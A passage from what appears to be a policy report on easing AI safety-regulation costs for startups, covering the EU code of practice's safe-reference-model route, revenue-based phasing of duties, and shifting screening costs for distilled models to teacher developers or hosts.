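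The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, divide it into basic requirements for all providers of general-purpose models and safety requirements for those whose models pose systemic risk. The safety part lets a developer compare its model with a "safe reference model" that has already been fully assessed. If the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and nothing else suggests a greater or different risk, the developer can skip the independent outside evaluation.

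This suits small firms, because most of them work behind the frontier and build models that resemble existing ones. It could save a startup about $116,000 at The Future Society's price. The requirement to score no higher also stops a developer from clearing a series of models that are each slightly more dangerous than the last, so GLM-5.3's developer could not have relied on an assessment of GLM-5.2.

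But the developer must know a lot about the reference model, including its design and safeguards. A large laboratory has that information about its own earlier models, but a startup usually lacks it for other developers' models. A startup also can't use a closed model as the reference for an open-weight one just because their scores match, since the closed model may be safe only because of safeguards on its owner's servers. The rule would help startups more if a public body assessed some popular open-weight models and published enough detail for others to rely on its assessments.

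#### Phasing in duties by size

The state laws already add duties as revenue grows. A capability trigger could phase in paperwork the same way. A startup with a flagged model might file test results and report incidents from the start, then add a quality system when revenue reaches $50 million and yearly audits at $500 million. Adding duties in several small steps also gives a firm less reason to stop growing than adding them all at one threshold.

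If a model can help someone attack a hospital, the danger is the same whether its developer earns $5 million or $5 billion. Giving the smaller firm another year to install safeguards would leave its model without them for that year, so subsidies or free tools would be better relief. Extra time makes more sense for preparing documents. Morrison Foerster notes that the delay in enforcing New York's amended act gives developers longer to prepare.

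#### Charging the teacher's developer or the host

A law could also make a larger company pay part of the cost. No existing law seems to do this for distilled models, and there are no estimates of what it would cost. New York's original distillation clause left the duties with whoever developed the student model. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) compares that clause with California's rules.

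Charging the teacher's developer is fair when it sells the teacher's answers for distillation. The developer earns money from the student and has probably tested the teacher for the same dangers, so it could share the results and add the cost of screening to its price. Charging it would be perverse if the student's developer got the answers through fraudulent accounts, because the victim would pay. If the teacher is open-weight, its developer earns nothing from the student and may be in China.

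Hosts are easier to reach. A cloud company that sells access to a startup's model could run the benchmarks and misuse classifiers, and spread the cost of building them over many customers. Screening would be harder for a site that offers free downloads. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and screening each one at $2,000 would cost over $4 billion. It could screen only new models above a certain size or number of downloads, which would probably leave a few hundred a year. But a developer that disliked the result could still publish the same file on a site in another country.
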